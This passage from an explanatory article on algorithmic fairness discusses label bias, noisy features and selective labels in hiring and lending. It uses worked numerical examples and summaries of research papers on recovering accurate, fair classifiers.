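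In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The conditions remain sufficient if the best classifier's error rate varies from person to person, provided that it never exceeds η and the base rates stay equal. They also prove a similar recovery result for arbitrary populations when the best classifier is itself fair and meets a further robustness requirement. Recovery is therefore possible beyond the original set-up, but these results still require a true population in which the best classifier treats the groups equally.

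It also requires the distortion to affect B's positive members at random. In the hiring example, though, the managers' mistakes affected only people with employment gaps. Model 1 had equal recall against the ratings and higher recorded accuracy, so a developer who required equal recall would have chosen the wrong model, while requiring equal selection rates would have led to the right one.

| Distortion in group B | Equal selection rates | Equal recall | Equalised odds |
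|---|---|---|---|
| Positives recorded as negative at random | Can work | Can work | Fails |
| Positives missing at random | Fails | Can work | Can work |
| Positives with a particular feature recorded as negative | Can work | Can fail | Can fail |

Equalised odds fails in the first row because some truly positive people whom the best classifier selects now count as false positives, but only in B. Blum and Stangl say that equal selection rates fail there too. This seems to be a mistake, because changing recorded outcomes doesn't change whom a classifier selects, so the best classifier still meets the requirement. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which equal selection rates recover the best classifier.

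### Noisier features instead of wrong outcomes

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, consider a different distortion, in which the recorded outcomes are right but the features reflect ability less clearly in one group. That group's positive and negative members are therefore harder to tell apart.

Suppose half of each group is qualified and test scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Unqualified people average 1 in both groups. Qualified people average 4 in A and 3 in B. The most accurate thresholds are 2.5 in A and 2 in B, which give recall of 93% and 84%. To raise B's recall to 93%, the firm has to lower B's threshold to 1.5, which reduces accuracy in B from 84.1% to 81.2%.

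Dutta and colleagues measure how separable a group's outcomes are using Chernoff information, which approximates how small the best classifier's error can be. For bell curves like these, it is the squared distance between the two averages divided by eight, or 1.125 in A and 0.5 in B. They show that when separability differs between groups, imposing equal recall on the best classifier reduces accuracy, as approximated by this measure, in at least one group.

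They also derive a condition under which collecting more features raises separability. If the firm gave B's applicants a second, independent test on which the averages were 2.24 standard deviations apart, B's separability would rise by 0.625 to match A's. Both groups would then have 93% recall and 93% accuracy, so equalizing recall would not reduce accuracy. The firm would have to pay for the test, but if its ordinary records are correct, it could use them to verify the gain.

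The result on "ideal distributions" is harder to use. The proof shows that for any fair classifier that is less accurate than it could be on the existing data, there is some ideal population for which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. That doesn't show that the ideal population resembles the real one. Two fair classifiers that disagree about many applicants might each have a different ideal population.

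### The assumption that records can't confirm

These recoveries all rest on an assumption about how the data went wrong, which the data alone can't confirm. Suppose the managers in the hiring example were right, and only 30 of B's applicants were qualified. The firm's records would be the same, but model 2's true accuracy would be 82% and model 1's would be 89%. The records therefore can't settle a disagreement between the firm and someone who prefers model 2 about whether the ratings are biased.

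The firm is also making an assumption, because measuring accuracy against the ratings presumes that they are correct. Wick and colleagues complain that researchers often cite label bias as a reason to build fair models and then ignore it when they evaluate them. This criticism is fair, but it shows only that both sides rely on assumptions.

Favier and colleagues offer a partial way out, because recorded data can sometimes rule out an explanation. In one of their invented datasets, the share of people with a positive recorded outcome varies by degree and sex:

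| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0% | 0% |
| Master's degree | 75% | 50% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% |
| Everyone | 71% | 27% |

Random changes to recorded outcomes within each sex can't explain the difference between men's and women's base rates. The share of positive records ranges from 0% to 100% across groups of men, which random changes would have prevented, so men's true base rate must be the recorded 71%. Among women with doctorates, 67% have a positive record, so at least 67% of truly positive women kept theirs. Women's recorded rate is 27%, so their true base rate is at most 27% divided by 0.67, or 41%, which is still well below men's.

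The data could mean that men and women with the same degree were equally likely to deserve a positive outcome, but a third of the deserving women were wrongly recorded as negative. They are also consistent with every record being correct. Favier and colleagues prove that, under their model of selection bias, no dataset can refute the claim that the base rates were equal but people are missing from the data. Their tests also require accurate probabilities for every type of person, which a small sample can't provide.

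Evidence from outside the records is more useful. Blum and Stangl point to alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The firm in the example could ask a new panel to assess 50 of the 70 people in B whom managers rated unqualified, without showing the panel anyone's employment gaps. About 14 of the 50 should turn out to be qualified if the managers were biased in the way described, and almost none if the managers were right.

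### Outcomes for people the lender refused

Repayment records are less open to prejudice than ratings, but they cover only approved applicants, a problem called selective labels. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of them repay. The lender can't know how many of the 400 it refused would have repaid. If all 400 would have, its decisions have an accuracy of 54% and a recall of 57%. If none would have, the figures are 94% and 100%.

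Testing a new model on the 600 borrowers doesn't solve this, because a fairer model usually approves people the old one refused. Laufer and colleagues add that even the outcomes a lender eventually sees can take years to arrive.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, fill in the missing outcomes by extrapolation. They assume that among applicants with identical files, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay, and that applicants with every kind of file have some chance of approval. Under these assumptions, refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same files. They therefore train a model on the approved applicants and use it to estimate each refused applicant's probability of default. In a second version, the model's estimates also replace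 the recorded outcomes of approved applicants. An algorithm then uses these probabilities to search for the model with the smallest disparity among those that predict about as well as the existing one.

They tried this on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Since nobody knows whether the other applicants would have defaulted, the researchers trained models on a fifth of the applications and used them to simulate funding decisions and defaults. They then hid the simulated outcomes of unfunded applicants from the methods they were testing.

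Extrapolation reduced the disparity in predicted risk while keeping AUROC similar. It also produced lower disparities than a method that reweights the funded applicants. When Coston and colleagues tested the models on funded applicants alone, every method's disparity looked smaller than it was among all applicants. A lender that audits only its borrowers could therefore underestimate the disparity among everyone who applies.

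The experiment doesn't test the central assumption, because the simulated decisions and defaults satisfy it by construction. Real loan officers may know things that aren't in the file, such as how an applicant explained a missed payment. If they approve the more reliable of two people with identical files, extrapolation will make refused applicants look safer than they are. The simulation also had little data to learn from, since a fifth of the applications would include only about 13 defaults.

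### What a lender can establish without that assumption

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, the 2026 paper whose definition of a better alternative was given earlier, gives a result that requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It applies when utility is accuracy and disparity is the gap in selection rates. The method fills in every missing outcome as if the existing algorithm's decision had been correct, which favours that algorithm as much as possible. If another algorithm still improves accuracy in both groups without widening the gap, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are.

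Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and its algorithm selects a larger share of A. The algorithm recommends refusing everyone with a certain kind of file, 50 people in A and 100 in B. Loan officers overrule it for most of these applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with this kind of file | 50 | 100 |
| Approved by loan officers | 40 | 80 |
| Repaid | 30 | 60 |
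| Certain to count as mistakes if the algorithm approved them all | 10 | 20 |
| Outcome unknown | 10 | 20 |
| Smallest possible gain in accuracy | 2 points | 4 points |

Even if everyone with an unknown outcome would have defaulted, approving this kind of file is correct for 30 of the 50 people in A and 60 of the 100 in B. It also raises the selection rate by 10 points in A and 20 in B, so the gap doesn't widen if A started at least 10 points ahead. The lender can therefore improve its algorithm without knowing why the officers refused the rest.

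The paper proves that when such improvements exist, a single alternative achieves them for every possible set of missing outcomes. It also shows how to find the alternative that guarantees the largest accuracy gain for both groups. But the requirement is demanding. If the officers had approved only half of these applicants and 75% had repaid, the lender would have recorded repayments for just 37.5% of them, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The existing algorithm would then be on the frontier for some possible set of missing outcomes, though not necessarily for the actual one.

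The theorem also requires some observed repayments and some observed defaults for almost every kind of file. A lender with a strict cut-off won't have these. If the lender assumes that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same file, it can use the paper's method to estimate the whole frontier and test for a better alternative. The method has not yet been applied to real data, and it still requires every kind of file to have some chance of approval.

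The lender could make that assumption true by approving a random share of the people it would normally refuse. If each repaid loan earns $100 and each default loses $400, the lender would lose $3,000 on 20 such loans with ten defaults, and it would learn very little from so few loans.
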